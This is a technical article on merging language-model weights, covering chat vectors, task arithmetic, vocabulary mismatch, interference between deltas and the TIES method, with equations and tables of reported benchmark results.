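# Combining chat vectors with other weight deltas: TIES, DARE and evolutionary merging

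## Chat vectors and the deltas they are added to

Model merging combines two or more trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, without further training. In language models, one ingredient of such merges is a chat vector, the weight-by-weight difference between a model that follows instructions and the model it was trained from. Adding a chat vector to a related model that has since been trained on Korean produces a model that can converse in Korean, using only one subtraction and one addition. Many merges add several such differences at once, such as one for conversation, one for a language and sometimes one for medicine or mathematics. One difference can weaken the effect of another in the same weights. Researchers call this interference, and methods such as TIES, DARE and evolutionary search aim to reduce it.

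### Base models and chat models

A language model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine which token (a word or part of a word) it predicts will come next in a text. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, which runs the model on an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but it may well follow a question with more questions, because pretraining teaches it to produce likely text rather than useful answers.

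Continued pretraining carries on with the same exercise on new text, usually in one language or one domain. Training still lowers the same loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1}; \theta)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x$ for a text from the new corpus. The size of that corpus varies a great deal. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, had 784 million tokens of Cantonese and Hong Kong material, and Ahmed (2026), in *Enemray*, had 20.9 million tokens of Hassaniya, the Arabic variety of Mauritania. Training on the new text alone tends to erase older abilities, so developers often mix in some English. Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, combined about 0.3 billion English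 tokens with roughly 3.5 billion in each of four Iberian languages.

Two further kinds of training turn a base model into a chat model, which developers also label "instruct". Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, uses prompts paired with good responses; Huang and colleagues used about 80,000 pairs written by GPT-4. Preference training then teaches the model which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns to predict human judgments, and training adjusts the chat model's weights to favour answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains directly on the preferences, but someone still has to collect them in the target language. Preference training also produces much of a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests.

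Teams working in smaller languages often have the resources for continued pretraining and little else. Cheng and colleagues had no large Cantonese instruction dataset to train on, and no open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) wrote colloquial Cantonese well enough to generate such a dataset.

### Deltas and task arithmetic

The idea that made the shortcut possible is older than the chat vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, took a model fine-tuned on some task $t$ and subtracted the weights of the pretrained model it came from:

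$$\delta_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

They called the result a task vector. The more general term, delta, means the weights of a trained model minus the weights of a reference model, entry by entry. A delta has one entry for each of the model's weights, and anyone can multiply it by a number, called its coefficient, and add the result to a model of the same shape. Adding $\delta_t$ to the base with coefficient 1 restores the fine-tuned model. A negative coefficient moves the model away from what the fine-tuning taught, and adding several deltas to the base gives a model that none of the original developers trained.

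Subtracting and adding deltas both worked in the first experiments. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting delta from the original model. This cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. They also fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, on eight classification tasks. Adding the deltas of two tasks kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models, and the best sum of all eight kept 91.2%. They chose the coefficient using held-out data. However, these experiments used image classifiers and small text models with one narrow task per delta, whereas a chat model's training covers a much wider range of tasks.

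Researchers only partly understand why adding weights should combine abilities. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers a partial explanation by finding that the internal features of a model carrying two deltas are close to the sum of the features of two models carrying one delta each. This leaves the question of why adding features produces a model competent at both tasks, which the paper acknowledges it cannot explain.

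### The chat vector as one of two deltas

Huang and colleagues applied the same subtraction to a whole chat model. With LLaMA2 as the base and LLaMA2-chat as its tuned counterpart, the chat vector is

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}},$$

and they added it to a LLaMA2 model after continued pretraining on Traditional Chinese:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{lang}} + \tau.$$

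This looks like one delta going into one model. But the language model is itself the base plus whatever continued pretraining changed. Write that change as the language delta, $\delta_{\text{lang}} = \theta_{\text{lang}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$, and the formula becomes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \delta_{\text{lang}} + \tau.$$

So the simplest use of a chat vector is already a merge of two deltas, each with coefficient 1 and neither with priority. Ahmed instead started from the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B and added the Hassaniya delta at 0.7, which gives $\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau + 0.7\,\delta_{\text{lang}}$. He fixed the 0.7 in advance and left choosing the coefficient systematically to later work.

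Huang and colleagues tested the models on the Vicuna benchmark, 80 open-ended questions that they translated into Chinese. The 13-billion-parameter merged model scored 7.03 out of 10, while the same Chinese model scored 6.13 after ordinary instruction tuning. Tuning the model first and then adding the chat vector gave 7.37. Chinese-LLaMA, which another team had trained, scored higher with instruction tuning alone (7.58) than with the chat vector alone (7.07). GPT-4 gave all the scores, with no human raters, so small differences are weak evidence. The merged models also sometimes answered in English.

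Recent results are also mixed. Cheng and colleagues added chat vectors to two Cantonese versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. On their Hong Kong benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter merge beat the official chat model by about 3%, while the 30-billion-parameter merge scored 1.94 points below the model that supplied its vector. The benchmark is multiple choice and does not measure which language a model reasons in. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the smaller merge still worked through a problem in Simplified Chinese, as the official model did. A chat vector contains every difference between the chat model and its base, including unwanted habits, and the formula has no way to select among them.

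### Several deltas, coefficients and averages

With more deltas the sum extends in the obvious way. For a reference model $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, deltas $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ measured from it, and coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_n$,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\delta_i.$$

This formula is called task arithmetic, and the models that contribute weights are called the parents of the merge. TIES and DARE use the same formula but first delete or alter some entries of the deltas.

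A different-looking recipe is the linear merge, a weighted average of whole models with weights that sum to one. It needs no subtraction, and it is easy to take for a separate method. For an equal average of the chat model and the language model, though,

$$\tfrac12\theta_{\text{chat}} + \tfrac12\theta_{\text{lang}} = \tfrac12(\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau) + \tfrac12(\theta_{\text{base}} + \delta_{\text{lang}}) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tfrac12\tau + \tfrac12\delta_{\text{lang}}.$$

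Averaging the chat model and the language model gives the base plus half of each delta. In a made-up example, a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in the chat model and 0.46 in the language model, so the chat vector is $+0.06$ at that position and the language delta is $-0.04$. Adding both deltas to the base in full gives 0.52, while averaging the two models gives 0.51, which is half as far from the base.

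An average of five models therefore keeps only a fifth of each delta. An average of the chat and language models alone can't keep both deltas at full strength, because their coefficients must sum to one, whereas in Huang and colleagues' formula they sum to two. If a linear merge and task arithmetic behave differently, part of the difference may come from how strongly each method scales the deltas.

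### Where deltas come from, and which ones fit together

A language delta comes from continued pretraining and can leave some weights unchanged. Ahmed trained small add-on matrices in 12 of Gemma's 42 text layers, so his delta is zero everywhere else. A domain delta comes from continued pretraining on specialized text, such as medical or legal documents. According to *GIFT* (2026), RE-Adapt adds the instruct-minus-base difference to domain-adapted models, and later work transfers such differences from one release of a model to the next, for example from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

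Skill deltas usually come from supervised training on an ability such as mathematics or code. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in which Bandarkar and colleagues trained one model on 200,000 English mathematics samples and another on 30,000 to 40,000 conversations in the target language, then merged the two to improve mathematics in that language. Deltas can also be taken from fine-tuned models that others have published. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible fine-tuned versions of the text model T5 on Hugging Face, the main public repository of model weights, and tried each one's delta on their own four fine-tuned models. The best choices raised average accuracy only from 78.1% to 78.6%.

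Subtraction and addition work entry by entry, so the parent models need the same architecture, with equal numbers of layers and matrices of equal size. They also need a common ancestor, because networks that compute the same thing can have different weights. For example, swapping two neurons within a layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Two networks trained from separate random starting points will put comparable features in different places, so entries at the same position in their weights are unrelated. Networks that descend from the same pretrained weights mostly keep their features where they were, because later training moves the weights only a little. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) notes that the chat vector is typically small compared with the pretrained weights.

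Ilharco and colleagues tested only models with a shared initialisation, which is the favourable case. They pointed to early work that tries to relax this condition by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's. Even with a shared initialisation, the parents' training can differ greatly. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) subtracts Qwen2.5-7B from its instruct version and adds the difference to Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a passage over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. It does the same with code models. Where the diffusion model had already been instruction-tuned, the addition improved all nine benchmark results, though the researchers had used some of those tasks to choose the coefficient.

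### When the vocabularies differ

Two layers of a language model depend on its vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write. The embedding matrix has one row for each token and turns the token into a vector. The output layer, or language-modelling head, has one column for each token and turns the final vector into probabilities. As long as continued pretraining doesn't change the vocabulary, the weights of both layers can be added and subtracted like those of any other layer.

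Adapting a model to a new language often changes its vocabulary, because existing vocabularies split text in underrepresented languages into many short fragments. Qwen2.5 has 152,000 tokens, but according to Yamaguchi and colleagues it still needs 3.48 times as many steps for a text in Amharic as it would with added Amharic tokens. The usual remedy is vocabulary expansion. Yamaguchi and colleagues train a new tokenizer on the target language and pick its 10,000 most frequent tokens that the model lacks. For each one, they append a row to the embedding matrix and a column to the output layer. A new token starts as the average of the old fragments that used to spell it, and continued pretraining then adjusts it. The chat model never had these rows and columns, so the chat vector has no values for them and its matrices no longer match the expanded model's in size.

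Huang and colleagues had this problem with Breeze-7B, a Traditional Chinese model that its developers had built from Mistral-7B with a larger vocabulary. They left the embedding matrix and the output layer out of the sum and added the rest of the chat vector from Mistral's instruct model at a coefficient of 0.5. The merge scored 7.77 on the Vicuna questions, against 7.34 for Breeze's own instruct version, so a chat vector can evidently be useful without those two layers. They reported no version that kept the rows for the shared tokens, so it is unknown how much leaving them out hurt the merge.

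Excluding the embeddings from a merge may harm the merged model somewhat. A chat model receives its input in a template, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends and whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Raw web text doesn't contain these tokens, so continued pretraining gives a base model little training on them. If the merge leaves out the embedding matrix, the inner layers include the chat training, but the special tokens keep their vectors from the continually pretrained model.

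Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a repair as part of ElChat, a method for cases where no chat vector is available. This happens when developers publish only the chat model, as Microsoft did with Phi-3 and Phi-4. ElChat expands the chat model's vocabulary and continues pretraining it on plain text, which damages its chat abilities. It then averages the inner layers with those of the original chat model along an arc instead of a straight line, although a linear merge gave similar results. Last, it copies the special tokens' embedding rows and output columns from the original. The table gives mean scores for Llama 3.1 8B after adaptation to seven languages (two for MGSM).

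| Method | IFEval (formal instructions) | GSM8K (English arithmetic problems) | MGSM (the same in Bengali and Telugu) | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat vector | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 3.04 |
| ElChat | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 2.92 |
| ElChat without the averaging | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 2.53 |
| ElChat without the copied tokens | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 2.65 |

Without the copied tokens, ElChat loses 21 points on GSM8K and most of its lead over the chat vector, even though the copying affects only a handful of rows and columns out of more than a hundred thousand. The ablation covers only ElChat's own merge, where continued pretraining had altered markers that once worked. None of these experiments copied the tokens into a chat-vector merge, though this would be easy to try.

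The simplest solution is to avoid the mismatch. Ahmed kept Gemma's 262,144-token vocabulary and froze the embeddings and the output layer during continued pretraining. His language delta is therefore zero in both, so adding it left the instruct model's markers unchanged.

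## How added deltas interfere

Adding a chat vector to a language model can make it answer in the wrong language. When Huang and colleagues added the full chat vector to the 13-billion-parameter Chinese-LLaMA, the model followed instructions well but answered only 20.9% of a set of Chinese safety prompts in Chinese. Halving the chat vector raised this to 99.9% but made the answers much worse and much less safe. In the table, "tuned" means that the model had instruction tuning in Chinese before the merge.

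| Chinese-LLaMA 13B | Vicuna score (out of 10) | Vicuna answers in Chinese | Safety answers in Chinese | Unsafe answers to insult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat vector | 7.07 | 65.0% | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Half chat vector | 4.61 | 100% | 99.9% | 47.5% |
| Tuned, no chat vector | 7.58 | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Tuned, full chat vector | 7.86 | 66.3% | 48.1% | 2.0% |
| Tuned, half chat vector | 7.89 | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |

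The English answers probably come from the chat vector. In one dialogue that Huang and colleagues print, LLaMA2-chat replies in English to a user writing in Chinese. A single coefficient scales both this tendency and the ability to follow instructions. The tuned model already follows instructions in Chinese, so half the chat vector was enough to improve its safety without changing the language of its answers.

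The researchers tried only the coefficients 0.5 and 1, and a value in between might have worked better for the untuned model. They also didn't add half a chat vector to plain LLaMA2, so some of the drop to 4.61 may come from the halved vector being too weak on its own rather than from interference.

The problem also varies between models. With the full chat vector added, Huang and colleagues' own Traditional Chinese model answered 62.6% of the safety prompts in Chinese, and a Korean model answered every Vicuna question in Korean. Interference can also affect abilities that come from the chat model. In the larger Cantonese merge by Cheng and colleagues, most of the drop in scores from the original chat model was on the English version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

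Losses like these could have four causes. Two deltas can change the same weight in opposite directions, or one can be much larger than the other. A merge can also count the chat vector twice, or subtract it, if its builder measures the deltas from the wrong reference model.

### Opposite signs

Each weight holds a single number, so when two deltas change it in opposite directions, adding them cancels some or all of the change. In the earlier example, the chat vector adds $+0.06$ and the language delta adds $-0.04$. The sum, $+0.02$, keeps a third of the chat model's change and reverses the direction of the language model's. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, describe opposite signs as the most direct form of conflict between deltas.

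The usual summary of how far two deltas agree is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(\tau,\delta)=\frac{\tau\cdot\delta}{\|\tau\|\,\|\delta\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a delta, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when two deltas point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and $-1$ when they are opposite. Song and Utiyama (2026), in *OptiMer*, measured it for Google's Gemma 3 27B, after continuing its pretraining separately on several datasets of a billion tokens each, including Japanese, Chinese, mathematics and code. The cosine between the chat vector and the other deltas was about 0.03. Between the continued-pretraining deltas themselves it was 0.29 to 0.31, which is still low. The researchers conclude that the deltas can be added without severe interference.

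Even perpendicular deltas have opposite signs at about half of all weights. Their cosine is near zero because the positive products from matching signs and the negative products from opposite signs roughly cancel. If pairs of entries follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share with opposite signs is $\tfrac12-\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 49% for a cosine of 0.03 and 40% for a cosine of 0.30. So a chat vector and a language delta will probably have opposite signs at nearly half of all weights, even in a merge that works well.

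At the other weights the two deltas reinforce each other. The share of the chat vector that the sum keeps, measured along the chat vector's own direction, is

$$\frac{\tau\cdot(\tau+\delta)}{\|\tau\|^2}=1+\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|\tau\|}\cos(\tau,\delta).$$

If a chat vector and another delta have equal length and a cosine of 0.03, the component of their sum along the chat vector is 1.03 times the chat vector's length, so the chat vector loses nothing overall. Opposite signs do net harm only if the weights where the deltas cancel matter more to the model than the weights where they reinforce each other. The sign election step in TIES rests on the assumption that such cancellation is worth preventing.

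### Unequal size

A long delta can dominate a short one even if their signs never conflict. Suppose that the language delta is perpendicular to the chat vector and five times as long. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\|\tau+\delta_{\text{lang}}\|^2=\|\tau\|^2+25\,\|\tau\|^2=26\,\|\tau\|^2,$$

so the chat vector supplies only $1/26$ of the squared length of the sum, or about 4%. The sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the language delta and 0.20 with the chat vector. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, prove the general version for any ratio of lengths and give it as a reason why merges fail.

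Differences of this size are easy to produce, because a delta's length depends on the learning rate, the number of training steps and other settings that developers choose for their own reasons. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP on eight tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other, for the same number of steps. The higher rate gave deltas five to seven times as long. Merging eight models of which just one had the higher rate, instead of eight trained at the same rate, lowered average accuracy from 70.4% to 63.6% with task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES. The individual models were about as accurate in both cases, so the loss came from merging.

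Shrinking the long delta to fix this can badly damage the skill it carries. Yoshida and colleagues therefore shrank it and then briefly trained the shrunken model to reproduce the predictions it had made before shrinking, using unlabelled images. This brought task arithmetic back up to 70.0%, and they found it worked better than stretching the short deltas.

The sum still contains the entire chat vector, so the figure of $1/26$ doesn't mean that 96% of the chat behaviour is gone. Yoshida and colleagues' explanation relies on an approximation in which a model's outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights. Under that approximation, the chat vector keeps its full effect on the outputs, and the language delta adds its own. The merge suffers if the language delta has a large effect on the prompts where chat behaviour matters, or if it is so long that it moves the weights beyond the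 range where the approximation holds.

For language models, the best evidence that scale matters comes from Song and Utiyama's merges. Their weights moved in a nearly straight line during continued pretraining, so a coefficient below 1 has much the same effect as stopping the training early. When they gave equal coefficients to the chat vector, a Japanese delta and a mathematics delta, the merged model scored 1.6% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. It wrote malformed code, for example without indentation. With the chat vector at 0.6 and only one of the other two deltas, the model scored about 68%. Searching for better coefficients for the same three deltas raised the score to 70.4%, with a large coefficient for the chat vector and small ones for the others. Rescaling deltas by positive coefficients doesn't change the angles between them, so the angles can't explain the difference.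 Equal coefficients with DARE's random dropping scored 65.0%, so the failure was also rather fragile.

Imbalance may also explain a poor result in *Extend Model Merging from Fine-Tuned to Pre-Trained Large Language Models* (2024), which merges Qwen1.5-Chat with Sailor, a model with continued pretraining on Southeast Asian languages. The parents averaged 61.72 and 54.11 on six benchmarks. A TIES merge averaged 44.55 and scored zero on one benchmark where the parents scored 54.21 and 34.65. Another method, Model Stock, averaged 61.53 with the same parents, so incompatibility alone doesn't explain the TIES result. However, these scores aren't enough to distinguish the effect of size from other causes.

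### Counting the chat vector twice

The remaining two mechanisms are mistakes in choosing the reference model, and they follow from algebra alone. Suppose a developer trains a mathematics model and a code model, both starting from the same chat model. Write $s_{\text{math}}$ and $s_{\text{code}}$ for what each training run changed:

$$\theta_{\text{math}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\tau+s_{\text{math}},\qquad \theta_{\text{code}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\tau+s_{\text{code}}.$$

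Someone who measures both models from the base gets the deltas $\tau+s_{\text{math}}$ and $\tau+s_{\text{code}}$. Each one includes the whole chat vector. Adding both to the base with coefficient 1 gives

$$\theta_{\text{base}}+2\tau+s_{\text{math}}+s_{\text{code}}.$$

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in the chat model, 0.58 in the mathematics model and 0.55 in the code model. Measured from the base, the mathematics and code deltas are $+0.08$ and $+0.05$, and adding them to the base gives 0.63, which is higher than in any parent. Measured from the chat model, they are $+0.02$ and $-0.01$, and adding them to the chat model gives 0.57. The first result is 0.06 higher because it includes one extra chat vector.

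With other coefficients, the merge contains the chat vector multiplied by the sum of the coefficients. Merging five such models at a coefficient of 0.4 each would double it.

Double counting also makes deltas look more alike than they are. If the chat vector $\tau$, $s_{\text{math}}$ and $s_{\text{code}}$ are mutually perpendicular and equally long, the two skill deltas have a cosine of 0 when measured from the chat model and 0.5 when measured from the base. A high cosine between two downloaded models may therefore mean only that both descend from the same chat model.

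### Subtracting the chat vector by accident

The opposite mistake is to use the chat model as the reference for a parent that never had chat training. Take a language model built by continued pretraining from the base. Measured from the instruct model, its delta is

$$\theta_{\text{lang}}-\theta_{\text{chat}}=(\theta_{\text{base}}+\delta_{\text{lang}})-(\theta_{\text{base}}+\tau)=\delta_{\text{lang}}-\tau.$$

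This difference includes the chat vector with a minus sign. Adding it to the chat model with coefficient $c$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{chat}}+c\,(\delta_{\text{lang}}-\tau)=\theta_{\text{base}}+(1-c)\,\tau+c\,\delta_{\text{lang}}.$$

Adding more of the language model leaves less of the chat vector, and at $c=1$ the result is just the language model without any chat training. Adding two language models this way at full strength would give the chat vector a coefficient of $-1$, so the merge would subtract it. Ilharco and colleagues' experiment with toxic comments showed that subtracting a delta can remove behaviour quite effectively.

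Both errors are cases of one identity. Multiplying out the formula for task arithmetic gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\sum_i c_i(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{ref}})=\Big(1-\sum_i c_i\Big)\theta_{\text{ref}}+\sum_i c_i\theta_i.$$

Changing the reference from the base to the chat model therefore adds $(1-\sum_i c_i)\,\tau$ to the merge. If the coefficients sum to one, the reference cancels, so a linear merge needs no reference and can't have either error. With pruning, the reference matters even when the coefficients sum to one, because it determines which entries of a delta are large enough to keep. The table shows how many chat vectors a merge contains without pruning, when every parent has coefficient 1.

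| Parents | Measured from the base | Measured from the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Two skill models trained from the chat model | 2 | 1 |
| One such skill model and one language model trained from the base | 1 | 0 |
| Two such skill models and one such language model | 2 | 0 |
| Two such language models | 0 | −1 |

For the parents in the third row, neither reference gives the single chat vector that the builder presumably wants. The solution is to measure every delta from the model where its own training started and then to add the chat vector once, as a separate delta:

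$$\theta_{\text{base}}+\tau+s_{\text{math}}+s_{\text{code}}+\delta_{\text{lang}}.$$

Song and Utiyama did this for their merges. All their continued pretraining started from the base, and the chat vector had its own coefficient.

The algebra is exact, but it doesn't measure how much a doubled chat vector harms a real model. The Chinese-LLaMA result is some reason for concern, because a single chat vector already displaced most of that model's Chinese.

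### Do conflicts between weights predict failure?

If disagreement between weights were the main problem, deltas that disagree more should merge worse. Cao and colleagues tested this with eight versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each fine-tuned on a different task from GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tests. They merged all 28 pairs with five methods and recorded how much accuracy each merge lost. Then they checked whether the losses correlated with four measures of conflict between the deltas: the share of weights with opposite signs, the average cosine and two comparisons of size.

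None of the four correlated statistically significantly with the losses under any merging method. The p-values, which give the probability of a correlation at least this strong arising by chance, ranged from 0.085 to 0.979 overall and from 0.379 to 0.882 for opposite signs. The usual threshold is 0.05, and one of the size measures came fairly close to it for two of the methods. With only 28 pairs, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled one out.

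Dmonte, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging*, trained small add-on matrices for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, separately for summarization, reasoning and sentiment classification. Deltas for the same task had low cosine similarity across languages, even related ones such as English and German, though the researchers had expected them to be similar. The similarity was lower for reasoning and sentiment than for summarization.

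The accuracy of the merges didn't track the cosine similarities between the deltas. For reasoning, the best merge was as accurate as a model trained on all five languages together (0.800 against 0.795). For sentiment, it was less accurate (0.724 against 0.750), and in English it scored 0.651, while a model trained on English alone scored 0.791. In Dmonte and colleagues' early trials, plain addition produced irrelevant output despite the low cosines. These deltas come from supervised training on a task, so they may behave differently from deltas from continued pretraining.

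There is a mathematical reason why angles tell so little. A delta's effect depends on the input as well as on the weights. Take a toy model with two weights whose output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where one delta changes only $w_1$ and the other changes only $w_2$. The deltas are perpendicular and never touch the same weight. Still, whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both nonzero, the second delta changes an output that the first was meant to set. *RAIN-Merging* (2026), which merges instruct models into reasoning models, proves a general form of this. For a small added delta $\Delta$, the disturbance to the reasoning model's outputs is approximately

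$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^{\top}FJ\big]\,\Delta,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and $F$ determines how heavily each change in output counts. Perpendicular deltas can still make this positive. To leave the outputs alone, $\Delta$ has to avoid the directions to which they are sensitive, and the angle between two deltas contains no information about those directions.

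### Conflicts between representations

Cao and colleagues had more success comparing the models' hidden states, the vectors a model computes on the way to its output. They gave the fine-tuned models the same inputs, five from each task, and measured how far apart their hidden states were in the last layer. Pairs with similar hidden states lost less accuracy when merged. The p-values ranged from 0.001 to 0.006 for four of the merging methods, but the p-value for DARE was 0.145.

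A simple geometric argument supports the measure. If two models' hidden states are some distance apart, any merged state must be at least half that distance from at least one of them. The paper's theorem builds on this to bound how well any merge can reproduce its parents' hidden states. The theorem assumes that every weighted average of the models keeps the same low training loss, which is hard to reconcile with merges that fail badly. It also doesn't connect distance to accuracy, so the paper's argument depends mostly on its experiments.

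These results are suggestive but narrow. Two of the eight GLUE tasks, WNLI and QQP, stood out for both dissimilar hidden states and large losses. At least one of them appears in 13 of the 28 pairs, so they may account for much of the correlation. In a group of eight other models, replacing one that lost 70.8% of its score in the merge reduced the worst loss to 17.8% or 19.1%, depending on the replacement. Removing the collapsed model was certain to bring some improvement, but the replacements did merge without collapsing. None of these merges involved a chat vector or a language delta.

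Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, describe a case closer to the Chinese-LLaMA problem. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into eight translation models, one for each direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, using roughly five to ten million sentence pairs per model. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Using task arithmetic to merge the four models that translate into English gave an average score of 21.35, about twice the original model's 10.84 but well below what each specialist scored on its own language. Merging the four that translate out of English gave 2.39, compared with 2.32 for the original model and an average of 18.22 for the specialists.

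In the middle and upper layers, the specialists activated almost the same neurons at almost the same rates, so they hadn't moved their skills into separate parts of the network. Their representations differed mainly in the last layer. Among the specialists that translate out of English, the similarity of last-layer representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.95 for the English source text but between 0.10 and 0.25 for the text being written in the target language. Among the specialists that all write English, it stayed between 0.78 and 0.89.

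A weak starting model only partly explains the failure. Gain and colleagues repeated the test with German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which the original model already translated better. Task arithmetic no longer collapsed, but its average score of 19.90 was barely above the original model's 19.41, so the merged model lost most of what the specialists had learned.

This fits the English answers from Chinese-LLaMA, where two deltas with different output languages also share the same final layers. Gain and colleagues tested the role of those layers in their best merge out of English, which averaged 3.61. Replacing its last five layers with those of the target-language specialist raised the average to 7.20, while replacing five random earlier layers raised it only to 4.20. The final layers therefore matter more than others, but even with them restored, the model remained far below the specialists,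 so much of the damage must lie elsewhere in the network.

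## TIES: trimming and sign election

TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", is a merging method that chooses one direction of change for each weight, so that changes of opposite sign can't cancel. In *TIES-MERGING*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) attributed the losses in earlier merges to unimportant entries in one delta diluting important ones in another, and to important entries having opposite signs. Their method needs only the deltas and two settings, with no training or data.

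### The steps

Take deltas $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$, all measured from the same reference model, and write $\delta_i^p$ for the entry of delta $i$ at weight $p$.

TIES first trims each delta separately. It keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero, which gives the trimmed delta $\hat\delta_i$. The fraction of entries kept is called the density. Yadav and colleagues usually kept 20%, because eleven fine-tuned models performed about as well on average with the other 80% of each delta set to zero.

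Next comes sign election. At each weight, TIES adds the trimmed entries and takes the sign of the sum:

$$\gamma^p=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\delta_i^{\,p}\Big).$$

This is equivalent to adding up the positive and negative entries separately and choosing the sign with the larger total magnitude. Larger entries therefore count for more, but several small entries can together outweigh a large one.

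TIES then averages only the entries whose sign matches the elected one. If $A^p$ is the set of deltas with a matching entry at weight $p$, the merged entry is

$$m^p=\frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{i\in A^p}\hat\delta_i^{\,p}.$$

Trimmed entries are zero, so they don't count towards the average. Finally, TIES multiplies the merged delta by a scaling factor $\lambda$ and adds it to the reference model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\lambda m.$$

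The table works through an invented example with four weights, a density of 75% (three entries out of four) and $\lambda=1$.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat vector | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Language delta | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Chat vector after trimming | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Language delta after trimming | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Sum of trimmed entries | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
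| Merged delta with TIES | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Merged delta with plain addition | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

All four sums are positive, so TIES discards the language delta's −0.5 at weight 1 and the chat vector's −0.6 at weight 4. Plain addition almost cancels the two changes at weight 4, but TIES keeps the language delta's full 0.7. The deltas have the same sign at weight 3, but trimming removed the language delta's 0.4, so TIES changes that weight less than addition does.

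### The original tests

Yadav and colleagues tested TIES on models that are small by current standards. They fine-tuned T5-base and T5-large on seven language tasks, such as question answering and recognising paraphrases, and used two sizes of the image model CLIP on eight classification tasks. They also merged eleven versions of the 3-billion-parameter T0 trained with (IA)³, a method that learns small vectors that rescale a model's activations without changing its original weights. For the scores below, they tuned the settings of task arithmetic and TIES on held-out data.

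| Models merged | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | Separate fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B with (IA)³, 11 tasks | 58.0 | 63.9 | 66.4 | 71.4 |
| T5-base, 7 tasks | 65.9 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 82.8 |
| T5-large, 7 tasks | 59.6 | 73.3 | 76.9 | 88.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | 65.8 | 70.1 | 73.6 | 90.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 8 tasks | 79.6 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 94.2 |

TIES beat task arithmetic by 0.7 to 3.6 points, but the merged models remained 5 to 17 points below the separate ones. On six tasks that none of the parent models had been trained on, the merged T5-large scored 40.4 with TIES and 32.3 with task arithmetic, compared with 27.6 for the original model.

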